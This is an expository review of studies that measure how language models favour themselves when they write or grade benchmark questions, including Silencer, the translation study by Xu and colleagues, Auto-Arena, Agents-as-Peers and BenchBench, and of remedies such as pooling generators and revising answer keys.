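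The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote tests with BenchMaker's procedure, and all seven took every test and served as the reference models. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, where the human-written test was MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, where it was MMLU-Pro. On a test with an average score of 60%, these are about 6.2 and 3.5 percentage points.

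When the same seven models are both candidates and references, their ratios on any test average exactly 1. The average self-bias is therefore the average of the seven own-test ratios minus 1, regardless of the models' results on the human-written test. Some of the models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, but such leaks change only each model's measured self-bias, not the average of 0.103.

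The ratios also don't detect any fault that raises every model's score by the same proportion. If all seven models make the same mistake in both the answer key and their own answers, all their scores rise and the ratios don't change. Self-bias measures unequal advantage, so a low figure is not evidence against shared bias.

Dividing by the average also corrects only partly for difficulty. A strong model might score 88% on an easy test where the average is 80%, and 56% on a hard one where the average is 40%, giving ratios of 1.10 and 1.40. If it had written the hard test, the formula would show a self-bias of 0.30 even without any favouritism. A weak model's ratio usually falls on harder tests, so these errors partly cancel in an average across models, but the figures for individual models are less reliable.

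### Why a model agrees with its own wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes of self-bias separately. For style, they had a model reword a human-written test and then take it, scored against the original answer keys. For topics, the model took a test made of its own questions, after OpenAI's o3-mini had reworded them and written the answer keys in place of human annotators. For wrong keys, the model took a test of human-written questions for which it had written the answer keys itself. They then subtracted the model's ratio on the original human-written test from its ratio on each of these tests.

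| Cause | Mathematics | Share of the sum | Language understanding | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question topics | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | | 0.068 | |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | | 0.058 | |

In mathematics, the three parts add up to a third more than the total self-bias, so they are not shares of one total. One likely reason is that writing a key for a question from another source is different from writing a question and its key together. The causes rank in the same order in both subjects, and that ranking is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

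Wrong answer keys favor the model that wrote them, because it tends to repeat the same mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose model A writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the keys wrong, which is about the error rate in the original mathematics tests. When A takes the test, it answers 80 of the 88 sound questions correctly and repeats its own mistake on 9 of the other 12, for a score of 89. Model B is equally able and also gets 80 of the 88, but it matches A's mistakes on only 3 of the 12, so it scores 83. The six-point gap comes entirely from the wrong keys, and B loses marks on some questions it answered correctly.

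In the BenchMaker study, Yuan and colleagues argued that wrong answer keys do not bias a comparison between two models if both are equally likely to match them. Wrong keys then only shrink the measured gap, so if 12% of keys are wrong, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.4. But the two models are not equally likely to match the wrong keys when one of them wrote the keys.

*Silencer* includes a short proof that models on average match their own keys at least as often as one another's. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a certain question. If the model sets the key and later answers afresh, the two agree with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the possible answers. If model j sets the key, the probability is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). With T models, the average advantage of keeping one's own key over receiving a key from a randomly chosen model is

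(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative. For example, one model might choose option A 80% of the time and B 20%, while another chooses A 30% and B 70%. The first matches its own keys 68% of the time, the second matches its own 58% of the time, and each matches the other's 38% of the time. On average, they match their own keys 63% of the time and randomly assigned keys 50.5% of the time, a difference of 12.5 points. The proof doesn't depend on which option is correct. If both models had the same probabilities, the advantage would be zero even if they were nearly always wrong.

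Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat a mistake. They took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors. BenchMaker's check, in which the generator answers its own question several times, would miss self-consistent errors.

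A second model might catch self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama was the larger model and the answers were free text, so two equally strong models choosing from a few options would probably make the same errors more often.

### Four remedies

Silencer changes how the generators write their questions and then how much of the final test each one contributes:

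1. Each generator proposes topics and other attributes for the test, such as the number of reasoning steps. Every generator then reads all the proposals, merges them into a list of its own, and writes questions from that list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the generators answer the reworded question. The original writer reads their answers and reasoning, and then sets the final key.
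4. The software pools the tests and gives a larger share to generators whose tests agree with the pooled result.

The original writer keeps a lot of control. It selects which of the other models' topics to adopt, and with seven generators it rewords about one in seven of its own questions. It also sets the final answer key, even if the other six models disagree. The prompt for this step has it choose an option, with no way to indicate that none is right.

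In the last step, the software starts by giving each test an equal share and calculates each generator's average score across the tests. It then correlates the generators' scores on each test with those averages. It sets new shares in proportion to the correlations, counting negative ones as practically zero, and repeats the calculation until the shares settle. Three tests with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would get 45%, 40% and 15% of the questions in the next round.

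Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting by accuracy and by a direct estimate of self-bias. They compared the inverse of each set of weights with the self-bias measured against the human-written tests. The correlation was 0.86 for weighting by agreement, 0.53 for the direct estimate and 0.34 for accuracy. Weighting by agreement therefore identifies the more biased generators fairly well without a human-written test.

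Giving the more biased generators smaller shares of the test lowers the average self-bias further than equal shares would. For example, if two generators with self-biases of 0.15 and 0.05 each write half the test, their self-biases fall to 0.075 and 0.025, an average of 0.05. If the first writes a quarter and the second three quarters, both are 0.0375. The average is lower, but the less biased generator has a larger advantage than it would with equal shares.

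Agreement with the pool is a good guide only if most of the pool is right. If five of the seven generators share a distortion, the tests from the other two will tend to get smaller shares, even though they are sound. The paper also claims to prove that the shares always settle at the same values wherever they start, but this is not true in general. If two generators' tests ranked two models in opposite orders, whichever test started with the larger share would end up making up almost all of the mix. Tests of the same subject usually agree better than that, so the flaw probably matters little in practice.

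### What each remedy contributed

The main experiments added a commonsense task, with HellaSwag as the human-written test, and increased the number of reference models from seven to 16. Each generated test had 50 questions per sub-task, such as algebra within mathematics. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 random selections of generators and reference models. These repetitions reuse the same seven generators, so they provide little evidence about how other models would do.

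The table gives the average self-bias for tests that began with BenchMaker's procedure. The numbers in brackets are correlations between the reference models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 (0.79) | 0.075 (0.69) | 0.106 (0.66) |
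| Rewording only | 0.107 (0.80) | 0.076 (0.68) | 0.111 (0.65) |
| Revised keys only | 0.111 (0.83) | 0.058 (0.71) | 0.102 (0.66) |
| All three | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| All three, pooled in equal shares | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| All three, pooled in weighted shares | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

The researchers repeated the full procedure with AttrPrompt, a simpler method for writing questions. Across the three tasks and both writing methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

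Pooling the tests reduced self-bias more than the three changes to the questions combined. Those changes reduced it by 17% in mathematics, 36% in language understanding and 15% in commonsense. Pooling the revised tests in equal shares then removed 78%, 85% and 81% of the remaining bias. Revising the answer keys lowered self-bias in mathematics by only 8%, although wrong keys were the largest cause.

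The table has no row for pooling alone. If pooling had reduced self-bias on the unrevised mathematics tests by the same proportion, self-bias would have fallen from 0.121 to about 0.026, compared with 0.022 with all three changes. A test builder with little time might therefore get most of the benefit just by combining tests from several models. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

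The questions themselves changed less than the first two remedies might suggest. Two statistical measures of how much the generators' questions differ in meaning fell by only 11% and 13%. The generators used a slightly richer vocabulary, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, previously the most repetitive, used far more varied word pairs.

Making the test longer did not help much either. Raising the number of questions per sub-task from 50 to 200 left self-bias at 0.021 with equal shares and lowered it from 0.014 to 0.011 with weighted shares. More questions reduce random error, but they don't reduce a generator's advantage on each question.

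### The dilution arithmetic

Pooling reduces self-bias so much because each model writes less of the test it takes. Suppose a test raises its author's score by b and leaves other models' scores unchanged. If T generators write equal shares of the test, only 1/T of it favours each model, and that model's advantage falls to b/T. A model that gains seven points on its own test would gain one point on a test it wrote with six others.

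Yuan and colleagues report the self-bias for pools of three to seven generators, which allows a rough check of the simple rule, b/T. After the three changes to the questions, b was 0.100 in mathematics. The rule needs one correction because the generators are among the 16 reference models, so their inflated scores raise the average against which each is measured. The expected self-bias is therefore (b/T) × (16 − T)/15.

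| Generators | b/T | With the correction | Reported, equal shares | Reported, weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The corrected figures match the reported ones for equal shares almost exactly. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the number of reference models varied between runs and the paper does not state which task these results cover, although the correlations suggest mathematics. Still, dilution seems to explain nearly all the effect of adding generators, without assuming that the models have opposing biases that cancel out.

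Weighting barely helped with three generators but helped more with larger pools. With three, the software has only three scores per test from which to calculate a correlation. The inverse weights correlated with the true self-bias at 0.45 with three generators and 0.95 with seven.

The correction also shows why a reported self-bias near zero can mislead. If all 16 reference models wrote equal shares of a test, the formula would give exactly zero, yet each would still have an advantage of about b/16 over a seventeenth model that wrote nothing. With seven generators, a model from outside the pool trails every member by about b/7, or 0.014, which is nearly twice the reported 0.008. On a test with an average score of 60%, a gap of 0.014 is a little under one percentage point. That is much smaller than the six-point gap on a single model's test, but it could still reorder models with close scores.

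A builder can avoid this by leaving the generators out of the published ranking, as with filter models, or by scoring each generator only on questions that other generators wrote. With the second option, the models would take different tests, so the builder would need to adjust for difficulty, as Marro and colleagues do.

The arithmetic is too optimistic if models related to a question's generator share its advantage. Three of Silencer's seven generators are Qwen models or built on one, and two are versions of GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors agree more often when they share a developer or base architecture. If each Qwen-based model benefited fully from the questions that the other two wrote, its advantage would be 3b/7, or 0.043, instead of 0.014. A new Qwen model that had written no questions would get the same benefit. Real family advantages are probably smaller and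 less regular, but the seven generators may amount to far fewer independent sources.

Mixing generators does not reduce a bias they share, and using models from different families may not help much. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family.

### Most of the wrong keys remain

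Silencer improved the answer keys only slightly. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of the original mathematics keys were correct, rising to 89.2% after the writers had seen the other models' answers. In a test of 1,000 questions, this would reduce the number of wrong keys from 123 to 108. That is a drop of about 12%, compared with an 88% drop in self-bias in mathematics under the full procedure.

Revision helped the weaker writers most. Claude 3.5 Haiku's share of correct keys rose from 83.3% to 88.4%, and Qwen-Plus's from 81.9% to 84.6%. QwQ-32B, which already had 92.7%, gained less than one percentage point. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.0% to 89.1%, so it must have replaced some correct keys with wrong ones.

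Some of these items may have been impossible to fix. In the BenchMaker study, Yuan and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found six faulty ones. Three had the wrong option marked as correct, and three had no correct option. Silencer's revision step can fix only the first kind, because the writer has to choose one of the existing options.

Even when the right answer is available, the writer has to recognise it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was often wrong. Confidence is not a dependable guide either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across models from different providers more often than chance would explain.

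The remaining wrong keys most harm the scores of the most accurate models. On a test with 10.8% wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 89.2%. A slightly weaker model could overtake it by giving the same wrong answers as the keys. This would not count as self-bias, and it could happen even if neither model had written any of the questions.

Sometimes the answer keys can be produced without the generator. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand human movement in video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in fixed question templates, but takes both the correct answers and the wrong options from existing annotations under set rules. Since wrong answer keys were the largest source of self-bias in Silencer, this should remove more of it than rewording the questions would. However, this method needs reliable annotations, and any errors in them would carry over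 into the test.

### How reliable the comparisons are

Because o3-mini was used in place of human annotators, the figures for key accuracy depend on its accuracy. If it shares mistakes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which come from the same developer, it will have passed some of their wrong keys. The hand check of BenchMaker, which uses GPT-4o mini as its default generator, gives some reassurance. It found 7.5% of items faulty, which is close to the 8.8% of that model's mathematics keys that o3-mini judged wrong. But the hand check covered only 80 items, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

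The human-written tests are an imperfect standard too. A statistical check for leaked questions predicts a model's score on the human-written test from scores on synthetic ones, and treats a higher score than predicted as a sign of leakage. The result was significant for two of the seven generators in mathematics and four in language understanding. A model that is better at the human-written kind of question would also score higher than predicted. Either way, the human-written scores are a doubtful target for more than half the generators in language understanding, which makes the reported rise in correlation less convincing.

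The mathematics baseline may also be partly model-written. MATH was originally an open-answer test, but Yuan and colleagues made it multiple-choice for BenchMaker, using the most common mistakes of four models as the wrong options. Three of those models are among Silencer's generators. *Silencer* does not say whether it used this version. If it did, the three models would look weaker on the "human-written" test and more biased towards their own tests, because a model does worse when the options include its own common mistakes.

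The correlations vary a great deal with the choice of models. BenchMaker's scores correlated at 0.967 with MMLU-Pro in the original study, but BenchMaker alone reached only 0.68 in the Silencer experiments. The original study used 500 questions per sub-task instead of 50, and its 12 models included very weak ones, such as Phi-2 and Vicuna 7B, which are easy to separate from the rest. Even the full Silencer procedure reached only 0.83 in language understanding, where self-bias was almost zero, so something else must account for the remaining disagreement. Leaked questions, random error in a short test and shared bias are all plausible causes.

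All seven generators date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would probably write far fewer wrong answer keys for school mathematics, which would shrink the largest part of the self-bias. But builders now want questions that are hard for current models, and the generators may again get many keys wrong on those. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors did not decline from small models to large ones, so better generators may still confirm a large share of their own mistakes.

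## Google's translation study and Agents-as-Peers: models that write and grade tests

*Silencer* used multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark against a key. Translations and advice have no such key, and the model that wrote the test often grades the answers too. It can then favour itself through the questions it writes (writing bias) and the marks it gives (grading bias). Yuan and colleagues split writing bias into its causes. Xu and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, used machine translation to measure writing bias and grading bias separately.

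### Separate tests of writing and grading

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. The researchers chose less widely used languages because leading models translate the common ones almost perfectly, which leaves little room for favouritism to show. They ran three versions of the experiment, with 200 texts per language in each:

- In the writing version, each model wrote a set of source texts. MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored the translations.
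- In the grading version, the source texts came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and each model graded all the translations from 1 to 6.
- In the combined version, each model wrote the texts and graded the translations of them.

Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text, then compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. If a model averages 1.2 on its own test and 1.5 on the others, its self-bias is 0.3 places. Google built both MetricX and Gemini, but a constant bias toward Gemini would raise Gemini's rank on all three tests and cancel out in the comparison.

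| Self-bias, in places | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grading only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading tests compound, but only Claude showed more self-bias when it did both jobs than when it did either alone. Its combined bias also exceeded the sum of the two. Gemini and GPT showed more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote, but they showed the most when they only graded. Averaged over the three models, self-bias was 0.35 for grading alone and 0.37 for both jobs. The comparison is loose because the grading-only version used different texts, but a builder who can fix only one problem should probably replace the judge.

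### Every model came first on its own test

These are the average ranks in the combined version, where a lower number is better:

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Average of the other two models' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

Each model ranks first on its own test. Claude gains the most, since it ranks last on both rivals' tests. A company that relied on Claude's test alone would still choose Claude. Gemini, however, shows no self-bias on the Kurdish texts.

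Averaging all three tests gives Gemini 1.40, GPT 1.42 and Claude 1.49, the same order as in the last column, so mixing the tests undoes the reversal. But the gap between Gemini and Claude is only half as large as in that column, because Claude keeps a third of its unusually large advantage.

A single model's test was more reliable when that model was not taking it. Gemini, GPT and Claude each wrote and graded a Bemba test for three weaker models, and all ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. The gaps between the weaker models were wide, so the order was easy to find.

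### Repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues attribute writing bias to the similarity among each model's texts. They measure this similarity with chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by the short strings of characters they share. They average each text's scores with its five closest matches in a set, then average across all the texts. Although the prompts varied the topic, length and style, GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against one another and about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's. In English, Claude's texts were almost as similar to the other models' texts as to one another, while GPT's were still slightly distinct.

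About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba had at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini got stuck in a loop and wrote one word dozens of times. When it translated the text, it replaced the loop with "various other activities". Gemini cleaned up such loops in its own texts somewhat more often than the other models did, which raised its score. But loops cannot explain Claude's bias, since Claude wrote none and had the largest combined bias.

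The models also chose easier texts when the prompt asked them to supply a reference translation along with the source. Asking for the source alone removes that incentive, but it did not remove the self-bias. On Bemba, when the models both wrote and graded the tests, self-bias was 0.52 without references and 0.59 with them for Gemini, 0.25 and 0.20 for GPT, and 0.76 and 0.62 for Claude.

To test whether variety helps, the researchers took each model's 200 texts and kept the 50 least alike. The table compares the results for these 50 with those for 50 texts chosen at random, averaged over Aymara and Bemba. A negative number means the model did worse on its own test.

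| Self-bias, in places | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, random texts | 0.207 | 0.240 | 0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | 0.170 | 0.195 | −0.045 |
| Both jobs, random texts | 0.342 | 0.256 | 0.616 |
| Both jobs, most varied texts | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.600 |

Writing bias fell by nearly a fifth for Gemini and GPT, and Claude's small advantage disappeared. Xu and colleagues call the effect more modest for Claude, but their figures show the largest drop there. When the models also graded, only Gemini's bias fell much. Filtering for variety therefore partly corrects writing bias, but it requires generating four texts for each one used and does little to correct a biased judge.

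Self-bias was much smaller when the models translated from English into Aymara or Bemba, at no more than 0.15 places. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' more varied writing in English. That can't be the whole explanation, because grading bias also fell to between −0.10 and 0.11 in the version with human-written texts. Judges may recognise their own style in an English translation but not in an Aymara one.

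The researchers also tried open-ended requests in the style of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The models wrote the requests, answered them and graded the answers. With English requests, Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias, while GPT's was 0.21. The Korean results were similar. With Bemba requests, self-bias was 0.39 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT and 0.18 for Claude. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in widely used languages, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT, whose bias was about the same in all three languages.

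### Auto-Arena's outside committee

An earlier system, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tried to prevent both biases. An examiner model writes the questions without being told that it will later compete. Two contestants answer a question, criticise each other and ask each other follow-up questions over three rounds. Five of the highest-ranked models then read the exchange, give their verdicts, read one another's verdicts and vote. The contestants and other models from their families can't be among the five.

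The family rule protects strongly against grading bias, and it goes further than Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which lets models from the contestants' families vote. Hiding the contest from the examiner protects much less against writing bias. It can prevent deliberate favouritism, but the models in Xu and colleagues' translation study wrote tests that favoured themselves even though their prompts did not mention that they would compete. The follow-up questions probably help more, because each contestant gets the same number of turns to ask them.

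Zhao and colleagues checked for writing bias with two models. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 30 mathematics questions and debated both sets. GPT-4 won 80.0% of the debates on its own questions and 76.9% on Haiku's. The researchers conclude that any self-bias is too small to change the ranking. But GPT-4 was so much stronger that it would have stayed ahead even if it had won only 60% on Haiku's questions. With about 30 debates per set, the true difference could be as large as 25 points, so the experiment could not have detected a bias big enough to reorder two closely matched models.

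Auto-Arena's ranking of 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. In a test with nine models, removing the committee's discussion lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.88. This drop is equivalent to two more pairs of neighbouring models swapping places. The judges still voted in that test, so it doesn't show how a committee compares with a single judge.

### Twelve models grade one another

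Later systems used more models as judges. In *Decentralized Arena*, all the models judge one another's answers. In *PeerRank*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) also have all the models write the questions. They later renamed the system Agents-as-Peers.

Twelve models from nine developers each wrote 35 questions, for a total of 420, on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Every model answered every question and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The developers did not filter or edit the questions. They had the models grade everything three times:

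1. with the answers in random order and the names of the models visible;
2. with the answers in a fixed order and the names hidden;
3. with the answers in random order and the names hidden.

The final ranking uses the third set of scores, excluding those that models gave themselves. These controls all apply to grading. The first answer shown gained 0.39 points on average, while the ninth lost 0.12, and random order spreads that effect evenly. Better-known models scored higher when the judges could see their names. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, and a few rated them lower. Margalit and colleagues say that these effects change the ranking if nobody controls for them, but for names and order they report only changes in scores.

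A smaller run in July 2026, with five newer models and 100 questions, shows how leaving out self-grades affected the ranking. In *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), the developers' company, Caura, reports that GPT-5.6 gave its own answers an average of 9.29, while its peers gave them 7.98. It finished fourth, but would have finished third if self-grades had counted, with 8.24 to Claude Fable 5's 8.22. In a group of 12, the same favouritism would matter less because a model's own grade would be one of 12 instead of one of five.

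GPT-5.6 graded itself this generously even with the names hidden, which fits the results of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Some of its 1.3-point gap is general leniency, because it also marked the other models about 0.46 points higher than the remaining judges did. Roughly 0.9 points are specific to its own answers. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.28 points understates how much it favoured itself, because it marked the other models about 0.43 points lower than the remaining judges did. By its own standards, it favoured itself by about 0.7 points.

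The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Margalit and colleagues converted the 12 models' scores into wins and losses between pairs of answers and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess, which reduces the effect of a judge's overall leniency. The rank correlation between the Elo ratings and the ordinary averages was 0.755, which corresponds to a typical shift of more than two places. The researchers' description of the two rankings as essentially the same therefore seems too generous.

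### Writing bias in a pooled test

Agents-as-Peers deals with writing bias by pooling questions from 12 models. To measure this bias, Margalit and colleagues compared each model's scores on its own 35 questions with its scores on the rest, again excluding self-grades. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions. Individual differences ranged from +0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but these also depend on how hard each model's questions were. The average is more reliable because differences in difficulty cancel out across the models.

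Because 12 models wrote the tests, Gemini's 0.41 would add only 0.03 points to its overall score even if it were entirely favouritism. Agents-as-Peers therefore limits both kinds of self-bias. It protects less against family bias than Auto-Arena does, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models in the group, and those models graded each other.

The 12 pooled sets of questions overlapped. A person who reviewed all 420 questions found 11 that several models had written word for word. Six models wrote the puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. After the reviewer merged reworded versions of the same task, 346 distinct tasks remained. The duplicates don't favour any one model, since all the models answer the same questions. But many of the duplicates are famous puzzles and trivia that a model can answer from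 memory, so they are shallow tests of reasoning.

### Peer consensus as the standard

A model that scores its own answers above other models' answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang et al. separate the two using "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of an answer. Xu et al. and Margalit et al. instead use the other models' judgments. This takes fewer resources, but it assumes that those models' biases are small or cancel out, and that the models don't all make the same mistakes.

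The first assumption can fail badly with only three models. Suppose Gemini, GPT and Claude translate equally well. Gemini judges fairly and ties all three for first place, while GPT and Claude each put themselves first and the other two joint second. Gemini then ranks first on its own test and second on both others, so its measured self-bias is a full place. GPT ranks first on its own test, joint first on Gemini's and second on Claude's, so its measured self-bias is only half a place, as is Claude's. Gemini therefore looks the most biased even though it is the only fair judge. Xu and colleagues' results mean that at least one model favoured itself, but their figures for individual models may partly reflect how the other two behaved. They acknowledge that human rankings would be a firmer standard.

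Margalit and colleagues compared the scores models received from their peers with their accuracy on two published benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Self-grades on TruthfulQA correlated with accuracy at only 0.54, which is a good reason to leave them out. But both benchmarks may have appeared in the judges' training data, and neither covers creative tasks or practical advice.

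Questions about current events are a harder case. The models had search results when answering these questions but not when grading them, so that they would judge only the submitted answer. A judge could therefore mark down a correct answer about something that happened after its training ended. These questions had some of the lowest scores and the most disagreement between judges. Margalit and colleagues suggest that conflicting search results or invented facts caused the disagreement, but judges with outdated knowledge would produce the same pattern.

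The problem may affect only some of the 77 current-events questions. Nineteen were about events from 2023 or 2024, which the models had probably seen in training, and 23 had no definite answer. The judges would have needed recent information for the other 35. In the July run, every model again did worst on current events, and Caura concedes that disagreements about the facts counted against the answers. Having the judges grade the 35 questions again with the search results would show how many of the low marks were mistakes.

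## BenchBench and later studies: how well models design tests

Agents-as-Peers gave each of its 12 models an equal share of the questions to write, regardless of how well each one wrote. Equal shares dilute each model's self-bias, but a weak model may add enough bad questions to outweigh that benefit. To judge this tradeoff, a test builder needs to know how much models differ in the quality of the questions they write.

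### A table of generators and answerers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had several generators write items based on four existing tests, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). Software summarised each test in a "domain card" listing its topics, typical terms, and rules about language and images. Every generator received the same card, along with quotas for topics, formats and difficulty, and wrote about 300 items. The study covers nine versions of the four tests, some in Chinese and some with images. Six generators wrote items for every version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast joined them for English computer science. A fixed panel of ten models (12 for English computer science) then answered the items.

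This produces a table with a column for each generator and a row for each answerer. The numbers in the invented example below are percentages of correct answers. A-mini belongs to A's model family, and D did not write a test.

| Answerer | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 76 |
| A-mini | 70 | 54 | 74 |
| B | 73 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 59 | 46 | 76 |
| D | 73 | 60 | 74 |
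| Average | 73 | 58 | 75 |

The averages show that B's test is the hardest. The spread within a column shows how well a test separates strong models from weak ones. Scores on A's test range from 59 to 90, but scores on C's test range only from 74 to 76, so C's test is almost useless for ranking.

Measuring self-bias also requires correcting for differences in test difficulty. Suppose model A scores 20 points higher on its own test than on B's. If C and D, which wrote neither test, also score 13 points higher on A's test because it is easier, only the remaining 7 points are specific to A. The same correction applies to A-mini, a model from A's family. If it scores 16 points higher on A's test than on B's, subtracting the same 13 points leaves a family advantage of 3.

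Zheng and colleagues measure separation item by item. They define discrimination as the correlation between answering an item correctly and doing well on the rest of the test, so an item scores zero if it gives no information about ability.

### Rejected items

A quality judge, which was given the answer key and several models' answers, flagged some items as ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. Automatic checks removed others for format errors. In total, the study rejected 1,776 of 16,669 items, or 10.7%. The last column of the table below comes from a separate check by two people.

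| Generator | Items rejected | Average discrimination of accepted items | Serious faults found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.30 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.21 | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.21 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.24 | 2 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.21 | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.19 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-5 mini did best on both automatic measures. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between rejection rate and discrimination, and suggest that many tests look hard only because they are faulty. With only six generators, the correlation depends heavily on GPT-5 mini and falls to about −0.15 without it. The item counts printed beside the pooled results add up to about a third of the accepted items, so these results may not cover all nine versions.

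The models' ranking also changed with the subject. The checks rejected 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's items in English computer science and 23.9% in Chinese. Qwen3-Next had the lowest discrimination overall but the highest in Chinese computer science, at 0.43. Test builders would do better to try generators on their own subject than to rely on a general ranking.

A test's quality depends on the faults that remain after the checks, which rejection rates don't measure. The human check was too small to measure them reliably. At least one of the two reviewers found a serious fault in five of 146 items, and they agreed on only one of the five. They found no serious faults in Doubao's items in this sample, despite its high rejection rate.

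### Answering well and writing well

Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 between models' skill at answering questions and their combined score for designing tests. At most eight models did both, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, found a closer link between writing and answering questions. Ten models wrote questions for one another over 3,600 rounds, and the opponent saw a question only if three outside models all accepted it. The rankings for writing and answering correlated at 0.76, similar to the 0.69 that Marro and colleagues found for author strength. Ranking the writers by rejection rate alone gives about the same correlation, 0.73. The link may be easier to see here because the models differed so much in answer accuracy, from 65% to 99%.

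There were still large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was given, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, compared with 8.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In some rejected questions, the worked solution contradicted the submitted answer. In others, the model had identified a flaw while checking but left the question unchanged.

A sound question can also be too easy or too hard to be useful. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Ask-E*, asked models to write a mathematics problem that exactly one of two given solvers would get right. The writing model could first try four questions on the pair. The best of five writing models succeeded only 44.9% of the time, and success was lowest when both solvers were large models, which are usually the ones that builders of new tests want to tell apart.

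### Scores on a model's own family's items

For English computer science, Zheng and colleagues compared each model family's score on its own items with its score on the other families' items. GPT scored 2.6 points higher on its own items, Qwen 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower. The other five families scored between 0 and 2 points higher on their own. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps may arise because some families write harder or easier items than others.

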